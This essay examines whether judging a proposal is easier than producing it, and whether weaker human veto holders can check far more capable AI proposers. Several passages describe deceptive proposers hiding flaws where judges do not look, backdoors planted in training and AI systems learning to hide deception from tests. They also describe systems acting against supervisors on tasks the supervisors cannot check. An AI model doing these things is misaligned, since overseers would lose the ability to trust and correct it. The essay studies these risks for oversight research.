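# When verifying a proposal is easier than generating it: what a weaker veto holder can and cannot judge

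## What a veto holder does and what the argument claims

A veto holder is a person or body that can accept or reject a proposal but cannot write or amend one. For example, a patient decides whether to have the hip replacement that a surgeon recommends, and shareholders vote on a merger after the directors have negotiated its terms. The proposer, who drew up the plan, usually knows much more about it than the veto holder. If the veto holder rejects the proposal, the status quo continues, so the patient keeps the bad hip and the two companies stay separate.

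The proposer may also be an AI system. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that once AI systems outperform people at nearly every job, companies will have strong incentives to let AI make the decisions, and that militaries and governments might follow. A veto is one of the more obvious powers for people to keep. Some software already works this way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, into five levels. At the fourth, the "approver" level, the agent involves its user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. One open problem the paper lists for this level is how to keep users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals.

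Whether such a veto is worth anything, when the proposer is far more capable, depends on an argument in three steps:

1. Judging a proposal is easier than producing it.
2. So a weaker party can judge proposals that it could not have made.
3. So a weaker party with a veto can stop the bad proposals and let the good ones through, and some control stays in human hands even if people no longer write any of the proposals.

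Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, stated the premise as "Evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending a plan to have AI systems do safety research while people check the results. Leike calls this a very general principle and gives examples from mathematics, sport, shopping and hiring. The mathematical examples are the clearest because "easier" has an exact meaning in them.

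### Generation, verification and certificates

Someone with no faster method can look for two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633 by dividing it by hand by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. They need to try only the primes up to the square root of 8,633, about 92.9, because the two factors cannot both be larger than that. There are 24 such primes. The first 23 leave a remainder, and the last, 89, goes in exactly 97 times.

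Generation means producing something that meets the standard, which took 24 divisions here. Verification means deciding whether a given answer meets the standard, which takes one multiplication: 89 × 97 = 8,900 − 267 = 8,633.

If the proposer says only that 8,633 is not a prime number, the veto holder has to repeat the whole search for factors. But if the proposer adds that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the veto holder can check the claim with one multiplication. The factors are a certificate, which is extra material that a proposer supplies so that a weaker party can check a proposal quickly. A certificate need not explain how the proposer found the answer. The factors would be just as good if they came from a lucky guess or from a machine that nobody understands.

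The gap between checking factors and finding them widens as the number grows. Two more digits make the range to search ten times as long, while the multiplication grows only a little. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

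Some true statements are harder to check. The number 8,641 is prime, so there are no factors to show, and the obvious check is to repeat the search by trying all 24 primes below its square root. Mathematicians have found cleverer certificates for primality, and Cook points out that some optimisation problems come with certificates that a solution is the best possible. Still, it is usually easier to show that a solution exists than that none does, because a failed search may have missed one. This matters for vetoes because a veto holder often wants assurance that a plan has no dangerous flaw, or that no better plan was available, and both are claims that something does not exist.

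### What P ≠ NP does and does not imply

People who defend the slogan often appeal to a famous conjecture in computer science. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, a long survey of the problem, gives the definitions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most the length of the question raised to some fixed power. Theorists use this as their working definition of "fast". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a set L of questions with the answer "yes" is in NP if there are a fast checking program M and a polynomial p such that

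x ∈ L ⇔ there is a string w of length p(|x|) for which M(x, w) accepts.

Here x might be the question "does 8,633 have a divisor between 2 and 90?", w might be the certificate 89, and M might be a program that divides and checks the remainder. Because the condition is "if and only if", no string makes M accept when the true answer is "no", however clever the party that supplies it.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. It is not known whether computers can also solve quickly every problem whose solutions they can check quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* illustrates the difference between checking and solving with a party. If the host says you must know Rose, by the dessert tray, you can confirm it at a glance. Without the hint, you have to walk round the whole room looking for someone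 you know.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that this does not settle P ≠ NP because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and the proof supplies no technique for handling ordinary computation.

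The belief that P ≠ NP therefore rests on indirect reasons, some of which now look weaker. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two. Many people have looked for fast algorithms for the hardest problems in NP and failed. Also, a fast algorithm for any one of those problems would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, which seems too good to be true. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling, and recent events support this view. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI refuted three widely believed conjectures about how hard particular problems are, all of which had rested on failed attempts without any comparable theorem behind them. One was the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c, where n is the number of variables. Fortnow's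 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)), which is below the hypothesized minimum but still far more than any polynomial. This doesn't refute P ≠ NP, but it shows that the gap in difficulty between finding and checking a solution is smaller than experts had thought.

If P ≠ NP, there are problems whose solutions computers can check fast but cannot always find fast. This does not show that verifying is easier than generating in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked fast. The conjecture therefore doesn't help us decide whether a tax reform or a defence plan is easy to check. Aaronson makes the same point about art, writing that the P versus NP question covers only "creativity whose fruits can quickly be verified by computer programs", and nobody has a program that recognises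 great plays.

A small change of wording can leave a question without a certificate. "Is there a timetable that costs at most K?" is an NP question if costs are easy to compute, since the timetable itself is the certificate. "Is this timetable the cheapest?" is presumably not an NP question in general, because no single timetable proves it. Harder classes beyond NP have no certificates of this kind at all.

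P and NP also classify problems by computing time, which may not be what separates the proposer from the veto holder. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people probably has less to do with computation than with having learned facts about the world that people have not. A surgeon has the same kind of advantage over a patient. A patient who can multiply can check the factors of 8,633 but cannot work out by arithmetic how often the operation goes wrong.

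### Three claims in one slogan

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean that checking is easier than producing, that checking is easy enough for a particular judge, or that checking still works when the proposer aims more for approval than for correctness. People switch between these meanings, but a veto requires more than the first.

Verifying a proposal can be easier than generating it even when the judge can do neither. For example, a proof might take ten years to find and a specialist six months to check, but a minister with one free afternoon could not check it. Difficult examples of checking also don't show that checking is as hard as generating. A comment on the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* makes this objection, saying that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation".

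Step 2 of the argument requires checking to be easy enough for the particular judge, given their time, knowledge and patience. A judge may be able to check a proposal even when checking is no easier than generating. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, yet a patient twelve-year-old could do either. Checking can also be much easier than generating and still be too hard for the judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a check that takes an algorithm little computation may be too much for a person. For example, comparing two entries in a schedule is easy, but verifying a long proof in one pass may require more attention than the reviewer has.

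Volume can also overwhelm a judge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI labour as growing like an industry while human oversight does not, so the share of actions people can verify falls towards zero. Using AI systems as checkers can hide the problem if they share the failings of the systems they check. The falling share is a theoretical limit, not a measurement, and it is a much bigger problem for a person who must approve every action than for a board that sees six large decisions a year.

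The proposer's motive also affects what a judge can catch. An honest proposer's mistakes can fall anywhere, so a judge who looks in the usual places will find some of them, but a proposer bent on approval will put the flaw where the judge does not look. This does not matter for multiplication, since no presentation will make 89 × 96 equal 8,633. Other checks can be designed to be more resistant. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who must decide whether a schedule meets J requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser always inspects the same few, a proposer who has noticed can hide a clash among the others and pass every time. If the organiser picks one requirement at random, a schedule with a clash fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the proposer does. With 200 requirements and a single clash, that probability is only 0.5%, but it does not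 depend on the proposer's honesty.

Leike concedes that proposals built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. The essay's example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody can plant in an AI model by controlling only the randomness in its training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the training code even after reading it carefully.

Some people hold that judging a proposal is easier than generating one almost everywhere, and by enough for a veto to work. Others hold that judging takes the expertise the judge lacks, and still others that a well-designed procedure for questioning the proposer can close the gap between the two. Proofs, code, experiments with weaker judges and records of past predictions test these views where somebody can eventually find out who was right. Policy and strategic decisions test them where the results are late,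 diffuse or dependent on what would otherwise have happened.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A veto holder can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is approving a proposal that fails the standard, and false rejection is turning down one that meets it. Refusing everything prevents all false acceptances and approving everything prevents all false rejections, but keeping both errors low at the same time takes skill.

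Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer who examines an AI system's claim piece by piece. The reviewer rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it after enough passed checks. If the rounds run out before a verdict, the claim is rejected by default, so the status quo stands whenever the evidence is incomplete. Because reviewers make mistakes, each additional check adds another chance of rejecting a sound claim, so more checking is not always better. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a false claim passes any one check half the time, that the reviewer wrongly fails a sound claim on 2% of checks, and that the checks are independent.

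| Checks required | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18.3% |

The solution is to make each check easier to do correctly. In a matrix multiplication example, Zhang and colleagues find that five small random checks keep both errors within bounds, while computing the whole product with the same total effort does not. They assumed the mental load of each task rather than measuring it in people.

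Whether it is worse to approve a bad proposal or refuse a good one depends on the status quo. Refusing a sound merger gives up a gain, but refusing a sound treatment for a fatal illness lets the patient die. A proposer who can make the status quo worse can therefore make refusal more harmful, and the veto then becomes part of a negotiation. The veto holder is also less likely to find out about a wrong refusal than a wrong approval. A bad plan that goes ahead will often fail visibly, but a rejected plan never runs, so there is usually no result to show that refusing it was a mistake.

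## The view that judging is easier than producing almost everywhere

People applied this view to politics long before they applied it to computers. Thucydides reports a speech that Pericles gave over the dead from the first year of Athens' war with Sparta. In Richard Crawley's nineteenth-century translation, reprinted as *Pericles Funeral Oration* (2020), Pericles says that "we Athenians are able to judge at all events if we cannot originate". Shearmur (2023) notes in *Popper’s Open Society and Its Problems* that the philosopher Karl Popper opened a famous defence of democracy with a sharper version, in which only a few people may originate a policy but everyone can judge it.

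Not every translation draws this contrast. In the Kosmos Society's revision of Crawley's text, *Peloponnesian War* (2022), the citizens are "at least able to judge, or even propose" public questions. Judging is still the lesser achievement, but Pericles no longer implies that most citizens cannot propose anything. In both versions he adds that Athenians think discussion indispensable before they act, so citizens hear the arguments about a plan before they vote on it.

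Aristotle argues in *Politics* III.11 that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and "the guest will judge better of a feast than the cook" (in the translation on the website Classical Wisdom). This is part of his answer to the objection that people with special knowledge are better judges of public matters. He also answers that ordinary people may judge as well as experts when they judge as a body.

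These users know what they want and how the product performs in use, which the maker may not. A veto holder often has the same kind of knowledge about a proposal. For example, a patient knows better than the surgeon how much the hip hurts. But Aristotle makes the claim only for some arts, and the pilot is also an expert in steering. The householder can tell that the rooms are cold but probably not that a beam is about to fail. A veto holder also has to decide before the proposal is carried out, whereas a guest judges the feast after eating it.

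### Christiano's examples from research

A much broader form of the claim appeared in a dispute about AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a list of reasons to expect disaster. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), took Yudkowsky to be arguing that people could not verify a very capable AI system's plans for preventing disaster. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that this argument is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The post states this mostly without argument, but Christiano gave several examples when a reader asked for some from different fields.

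Recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one. Christiano thinks this is true even in theoretical areas that are not yet formalised, where a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea they couldn't have come up with. The judge in this example is still a researcher in the field. To judge a machine learning paper, they also need information that the paper usually doesn't contain, such as the code or another team's replication results.

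Software is easier to check than to write if the judge can use the program, get clear explanations of what the author did and why, and have the author write good tests. But the explanations and tests come from the author, who could hide a fault by giving a misleading explanation and leaving out the test that would expose it.

Physics has less of this problem. A physicist who could never have invented general relativity can check that it explains known phenomena, and the observations do not depend on the proposer's good faith. Christiano adds that it is easier to verify how the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, supports a claim than to design and build the collider.

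Christiano finds it completely clear that judging computer hardware is easier than producing it if the judge can run experiments on the finished graphics chip or quantum computer. He thinks judging a design and a manufacturing process is almost certainly easier than creating them too, but he has less first-hand experience of that. Judging plans like these is closer to exercising a veto, because a veto holder usually decides before there is anything to test.

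The last group is what Christiano calls fuzzy domains, including philosophy, futurism and ideas about alignment. Evaluating work in these fields seems meaningfully easier to him than producing it, particularly if the judge can demand a convincing justification. He concedes that the evidence here is less objective and that other people have different intuitions. Demanding a justification helps only if sound ideas are easier to justify convincingly than unsound ones.

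Other commenters objected that this view might fail when the proposer is trying to deceive. Christiano replied that someone who tries as hard as possible to make hardware that people will think is useful will typically end up making useful hardware. Making useless hardware that fools everyone is possible but apparently much harder. And if someone else explains why the hardware is useless, recognising that the explanation is right is much easier than building the fake.

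### A critic who points to the flaw

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike builds a method on this last idea, imagining a language model that writes a code base too large for a person to review reliably. A second model, the critic, looks for bugs. When it finds one, it supplies a certificate that the bug exists by naming the line and an input for which the program does the wrong thing. The person only has to confirm the error. Suppose the program calculates wages, and the critic reports that anyone hired on 29 February gets paid twice. The person can enter that date and check the result without reading the other 50,000 lines.

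Some evidence suggests that critics help. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them, although the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people.

Leike hopes to extend the method in levels. Level one contains the tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves. Level two contains those they can evaluate with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, such as finding individual bugs. At level three they use a level-two assistant, and so on. The levels become necessary when the evidence for a flaw is itself hard to check. For instance, if only a long and complicated test case can show that a bug exists, the person may need another assistant to look for mistakes in it.

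The critic makes it much easier to reject a bad proposal, but it does less to justify accepting a good one. A confirmed bug proves that the code is faulty, but a critic that finds nothing may have missed a problem, as Leike grants. The person then has to decide how far to trust the critic, which Leike describes as a core difficulty. A capable system may be better than its supervisors at identifying which tasks they can evaluate, and may act without regard to their wishes on the others.

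Leike also accepts that some tasks are harder to evaluate than to perform. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Code is another possible exception if the judge cannot run it. A reviewer who fears that a program will attack the computer has to read it before running it, and Leike thinks rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

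### What makes a task checkable

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives a more selective account, describing the asymmetry as being everywhere but including tasks that lack it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Some data-processing programs take about as long to check as to write, because the checker has to follow every step of somebody else's code. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. Proposing the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years. Checking every statement in an essay can also take longer than writing it.

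Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

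The list describes what is useful for training AI systems, which learn from very large numbers of graded attempts. For a veto holder who makes six decisions a year, checks can take weeks if the decision can wait, and they do not have to run in parallel. Ranking is also less important, since the veto holder only has to compare one proposal with the status quo. Objective truth and low noise matter just as much, because without them the veto holder cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one however long the check takes. In the diet example, people might agree that a good diet keeps them healthy, but the result comes years later, and by then exercise, illness and luck have also affected their health.

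Preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition problem in mathematics may be hard to mark from scratch, but anyone with the answer key can mark it at once. A good set of test cases likewise makes programming exercises easier to check. Sometimes preparation helps only a little, as in Wei's example of a request to name a Dutch football player. A list of famous players would settle many answers, but the marker would still have to look up the rest.

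Somebody has to do this preparation, and it saves the most time when the same check applies to many proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing the tests for an exercise takes 40 hours, running them takes a minute per program, and reviewing one program by hand takes two hours. For 1,000 programs, the tests save more than 1,900 hours. For a single program, they take 38 hours more than reviewing it by hand. The saving also depends on whether the tests check what the veto holder cares about. A government considering one pension reform has only one proposal to check, and nobody can give it an answer key.

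Wei also concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which the essay calls verifier's law. Wei therefore expects AI to be much better at tasks that are easy to check than at others. If this is right, an AI proposer's work will be most impressive where a veto holder can check it, and its success there may lead people to trust it on questions the veto holder cannot check.

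### Evidence from hiring and buying

People who hold the view also point out that societies already depend on judging being easier than producing. Employers hire people to do jobs that the employers could not do, and customers buy phones that they could not build. Leike's essay argues that companies must spend much less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend on their work, because matching that effort would make no economic sense. If these evaluations were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be practically random, and companies that skipped evaluation should be outcompeting those that did it.

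Leike applies similar reasoning to research. If new ideas were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved an important problem could not convince others, who would each have to solve it themselves. The spread of good ideas is evidence that people can recognise at least some of them. But bad ideas spread too, so the spread of good ones does not show that people can reliably tell the two apart.

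The most precise figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When separate committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. The higher actual rate shows that short reviews do detect something. But the reviewers were researchers in the same field as the authors, and two committees can agree and both be wrong.

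People also delegate tasks when they can't judge the results, so delegation alone doesn't prove that they can. Leike's own example is nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim. People still buy them, even though testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment and most customers can only take them and see how they feel. Hiring and phones are better evidence because the people deciding can see results. An employer sees months of work and can dismiss a bad employee, and a buyer can read other owners' reviews before choosing.

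### What the view implies for policy

If judging is easier than producing in policy too, a minister or a legislature should be able to turn down bad plans from a proposer who understands the subject far better. They would do this as Christiano and Leike describe, by asking for explanations, demanding evidence and hearing from critics. The plans they accept should then turn out better than those they reject, and with better critics they should accept fewer bad plans.

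Proponents of the general claim are more cautious about policy. Christiano's examples all come from research and technology. When asked about the higher levels of the scheme, Leike suggested that people evaluate such work badly and that this is partly why institutions fail to serve their purpose. He gave economic policy as an example and did not know whether anyone has a good way to tell which policies are good. Sceptics go further and argue that a judge without expertise does not know which questions to ask.

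Popper's defence of democracy requires less of the judges. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), Popper admits that voters often misjudge a policy, but argues that people who have lived under a government are at least somewhat qualified to judge it. On election day they decide whether to dismiss the government. That power is valuable, but it cannot stop a policy before it takes effect. Shearmur also doubts that present institutions help citizens turn their dissatisfaction into criticism of a particular policy, rather than an expression of how they feel about it.

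The summer after Pericles praised the Athenians' judgment, a second invasion ruined their land, plague broke out in the city, and they blamed him for persuading them to fight. In Jeremy Mynott's translation of Thucydides (2013), Pericles answers that they had supported the decision, and that if they had done so because they thought him better qualified than others, they could not now accuse him of misconduct. On that account, they had relied on their opinion of the proposer as well as on the merits of the plan. The plan was still hard to judge after they had lived through its results, because the effects of the war and the plague were hard to separate. People from the countryside had crowded into stifling huts in the city, which made the suffering worse.

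## The view that judging takes the expertise the judge lacks

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a doctor from a pretender. Critias has just defined temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what is and is not knowledge. A veto holder seems to need exactly this. Rulers who had it would not have to know medicine or building themselves. They would find the people who did, hand them the work and stop everyone else from attempting it, so the city would run without mistakes.

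Socrates then imagines such a ruler examining a doctor. Talking about knowledge in general won't help, because the doctor's expertise is in health and disease. The ruler has to judge whether what the doctor says in actual cases is true and whether the treatment is right. Critias agrees that only another doctor could do that. If so, people can pick out the genuine experts only in their own craft.

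Patients can also judge by whether they get better. Nobody needs medical training to notice that a new hip has stopped hurting. But a veto holder has to decide before the operation, with only the surgeon's proposal to look at, and Socrates' argument is hardest to answer in that situation.

### Programs that halt and piles of sand

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has defended a modern version of this view, often in direct argument with Christiano. One of his examples comes from computing. Some programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run for ever. Generating a program that halts is easy, since one that prints a single word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no verification procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

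Christiano answered that a judge can avoid hard cases by asking for a proposal that is easier to check. His example was a person who has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some agreement about what "tall" means for a heap of sand, but the judge can ask for a taller pile, and the person can make one of twelve inches. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear, and a well-meaning proposer can easily write one that obviously halts.

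The judge can also insist on a certificate, such as the factors of 8,633, and refuse any proposal without one. Many websites restrict what users submit in a similar way. Checking that HTML, the code behind web pages, contains nothing harmful is hard, so these sites let users write only in a simpler format that leaves out the dangerous parts.

A veto holder can do this without any right to amend. For example, a board can refuse every merger whose financing it cannot follow. The drawback is that the veto holder will also reject some good plans that cannot be made simple.

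Wentworth replies that sending back unclear proposals does not help with proposals that only seem clear. Suppose the judge wants a program that keeps a pump running and so must never stop. A proposer could write code that looks certain to run forever but contains a trick that stops it after a year. To be safe, the judge has to rule out every trick, while the proposer only has to find one that this judge will miss. Christiano accepts that such tricks are possible, but expects that someone else could point the trick out, and that the judge would then stop thinking the program was obviously safe.

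### Faults that buyers never check

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) uses household objects as examples, including a keyboard, a carpet and a refrigerator. Wentworth predicts that research into any one of them would usually reveal faults that the buyer had not noticed and whose removal would have been worth the cost to the buyer. Manufacturers have no reason to spend money removing faults that buyers don't notice. For instance, people adjust to a badly placed screen by holding their necks at an awkward angle without thinking about it, and when their necks hurt hours later they have to work out why.

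Christiano draws the opposite lesson from everyday life, where people constantly rely on work they could not have done themselves. Wentworth thinks this experience is misleading because people mostly outsource tasks whose results are easy to check. If that is right, people's success at hiring and shopping is little evidence that a minister can judge a pension reform.

Other people objected to the household examples. One commenter pointed out that somebody with unlimited time could improve almost anything, but a buyer with an hour to spare only has to choose well enough. The same commenter had found that reading about popular products mostly turned up good features. It is also easier to check that a water bottle doesn't leak than to make one that doesn't. This is a fair defence of the claim that judging is easier than producing, but it doesn't explain away the buyer whose desk gave them a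 sore neck. Wentworth admits that testing the prediction would take a lot of detailed research into many different objects, and gives no count of how often it holds.

A certificate does not always help either. Wentworth imagines an AI system that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator best serves the buyer's long-term values. The buyer might be able to check every step and still not know whether the proof's assumptions about those values are right.

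### The product with 100 workers

Some failures remain hard to judge even after they happen. Wentworth describes an expensive product that works only if all 100 people building it do their part correctly. One of them makes a backup connector. The product fails at launch, and it would take another large and expensive investigation to tell whether the connector caused the failure.

The failure is only weak evidence that the connector is faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 workers gets their part right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The product then works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and fails about 63% of the time. The chance that the connector is faulty rises from 1% before the launch to only 0.01/0.634, or about 1.6%, after a failure.

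Christiano's answer about the sand partly applies here too, because a customer could refuse any design whose parts nobody can test separately. That works for connectors but is harder for a plan whose parts take effect only together, such as a reform of taxes, benefits and pensions. The company could also penalise all 100 workers whenever the product fails, to give each of them a reason to be careful. But they would want higher pay for bearing the risk of other people's mistakes, and the company would still not know whose part was faulty.

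### Flaws that are easy to confirm once shown

Christiano's main answer to hidden flaws is that a critic can look for them, as in Leike's method, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He therefore asked for an example of a security hole that stays hard to confirm even after someone has correctly explained it.

Wentworth suggested looking at competitions for deliberately unreadable computer programs and at jury trials. Wentworth argued that juries are unreliable, so there must be cases in which one lawyer correctly explains the flaw in the other's argument and ordinary people cannot tell. Another commenter objected that juries can go wrong for other reasons, so their mistakes don't show that they failed to follow a correct explanation.

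Even if Christiano is right about explained flaws, confirming one flaw does not show that there are no others. A developer can fix 19 security holes that a critic has found and still miss a twentieth that an attacker can use. Fixing flaws one at a time can also fail because the fixes conflict, as when a change that prevents false acceptances causes more false rejections.

Reviewers also cannot count the flaws they miss. Wentworth argues that people would mostly fail to notice cases in which judging had failed, so it means little that they know of few. Suppose reviewers have found nine serious flaws in 100 plans. Their record would look the same whether they had caught 90% of ten flaws or 10% of 90. Unlike ordinary experience, experiments in which somebody plants known flaws can distinguish these cases.

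This argument removes one reason for thinking that hidden flaws are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. Wentworth accepts that both sides then have to rely on what they believed beforehand.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

Mathematics has at least one case in which the hidden flaw did come to light. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof in 1879. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, another mathematician read the paper before publication and simplified it, Kempe published two improved versions, and the proof won great acclaim.

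The central idea is a way to free a colour for a country that is still blank. Suppose its four neighbours, in order around it, are red, yellow, green and blue. We start from the red neighbour and follow the connected countries that are red or green.

- If this chain does not reach the green neighbour, swap red and green all along it. The red neighbour turns green, so the blank country can be red.
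- If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it forms a barrier between the yellow neighbour and the blue one. A chain of yellow and blue countries that starts from the yellow neighbour therefore cannot reach the blue one, and swapping the two colours along it makes yellow available.

Kempe made two colour swaps when an uncoloured country had five neighbours. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* explains that this was the mistake, which Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, pointed out in 1890. Each swap is valid by itself, but making both at once can leave two neighbouring countries with the same colour. Sipka writes in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that the rest of the mathematical community had missed the error for eleven years.

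The conditions for judging Kempe's proof were nearly ideal. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, the readers were experts, and Kempe was not trying to deceive them. They still accepted a faulty proof, so even experts can miss a flaw in plain view, and a minister or a shareholder would have done no better.

But the case also supports Christiano. Once Heawood had shown the flaw, Kempe reported it to the London Mathematical Society and admitted he could not repair it. According to MacTutor, Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the same error in 1896, apparently without knowing Heawood's paper. So a good mathematician who examined the right step could find the mistake, and perhaps very few readers had examined it.

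Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using 1,200 hours of computer time. Because the theorem is true, anyone who had relied on Kempe's conclusion would have come to no harm, and so would never have learned from experience that his argument was bad.

### Cognitive islands

Kempe's readers could at least recognise the mistake when they saw it. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* is about fields in which an outsider cannot even tell whom to ask. Nguyen, a philosopher, calls a field a cognitive island if only its experts can assess one another. A field must meet two conditions to be a cognitive island.

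One is that the field has no test of expertise whose result an outsider can understand. Axe-throwing and car repair have such tests, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target or the car starts. (The philosopher Alvin Goldman likewise thinks that an expert's past successes are a novice's most promising guide.) Number theory seems to have no such test, and Nguyen cannot tell a good number theory proof from mechanically generated rubbish.

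The other condition is that the field has no links to a field with such a test. Particle physics is not an island, because even though most people cannot assess it directly, nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work.

Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands and mentions philosophy, literary theory and perhaps macroeconomics as other candidates, but doesn't try to prove that any of these fields is one. Isolation comes in degrees. High finance before the mortgage crash had some tests, but they were so obscure that it may have worked much like an island for a time. Nguyen suggests calling such a field a cognitive swamp. Many policies that governments have to approve probably fall into this category, since their results appear eventually but are hard to interpret.

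The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless because the only people who can recognise an expert are those who don't need the advice. Nguyen answers that most people are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. For example, someone may find that an adviser keeps raising objections they had not thought of, and that on reflection the adviser is usually right. They then have good reason to think the adviser is the better judge, although they still use their own judgment to decide this.

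Nguyen therefore concludes that experts are useful on an island but cannot be relied on to correct bad judgment. People whose judgment is badly wrong will pick advisers who share their mistakes, and will become more confident when those advisers agree with them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are honest and diligent. For the same reason, a divided legislature cannot settle an argument by asking the experts. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who is an economist, but they will trust different economists.

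### Yudkowsky's worry about alignment proposals

Yudkowsky thinks people lack the expertise needed to judge ideas for making AI safe. Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) discusses how to hand safety research over to AI systems. In a comment on it, Yudkowsky asks how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could ever be justified in trusting an AI system to supply good ones.

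The comment imagines that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, wanted an AI system to say honestly whether the foundation's expectation of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. According to the comment, whenever the foundation holds an essay contest on what it has got wrong, its judges award the prize to someone who thinks the danger is even smaller than the foundation does. An AI system trained on those judges' approval would learn to exploit their blind spots. Yudkowsky says that MIRI, the institute he founded, would have the same problem.

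Clymer agrees that training a system to say what its judges want to hear would fail, and proposes small steps instead. People would first build an AI system that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it would build a system that imitates six months of work, which would build one that imitates twelve, and so on up to many decades. Each system would have to judge only a slightly more capable successor, mainly by making sure it was not pretending to share their aims.

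Every step still has to work. Going from three months to 64 years takes eight doublings. If each had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of preserving the original aims, all eight would succeed only about 66% of the time. Clymer concedes that errors could build up, but expects the systems to watch for them and correct each other.

Several people doubted this. Yudkowsky compared it to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Another commenter argued that training a system not to show signs of deception may only teach it to hide them, and that its developers mostly won't know whether it has stopped deceiving them or learned to hide it. One suggestion was to keep the test for deception out of training and use it only to decide whether to discard a system and try another method. This makes it harder for a system to learn to pass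 the test, but the test can still miss deception.

Clymer then called the chain of imitators only an illustration. In practice, developers would train AI systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then test whether the systems revise their conclusions in response to evidence as the most reasonable people would. If a system passes and is not deceiving anyone, Clymer would trust its conclusions about alignment even where people cannot check them.

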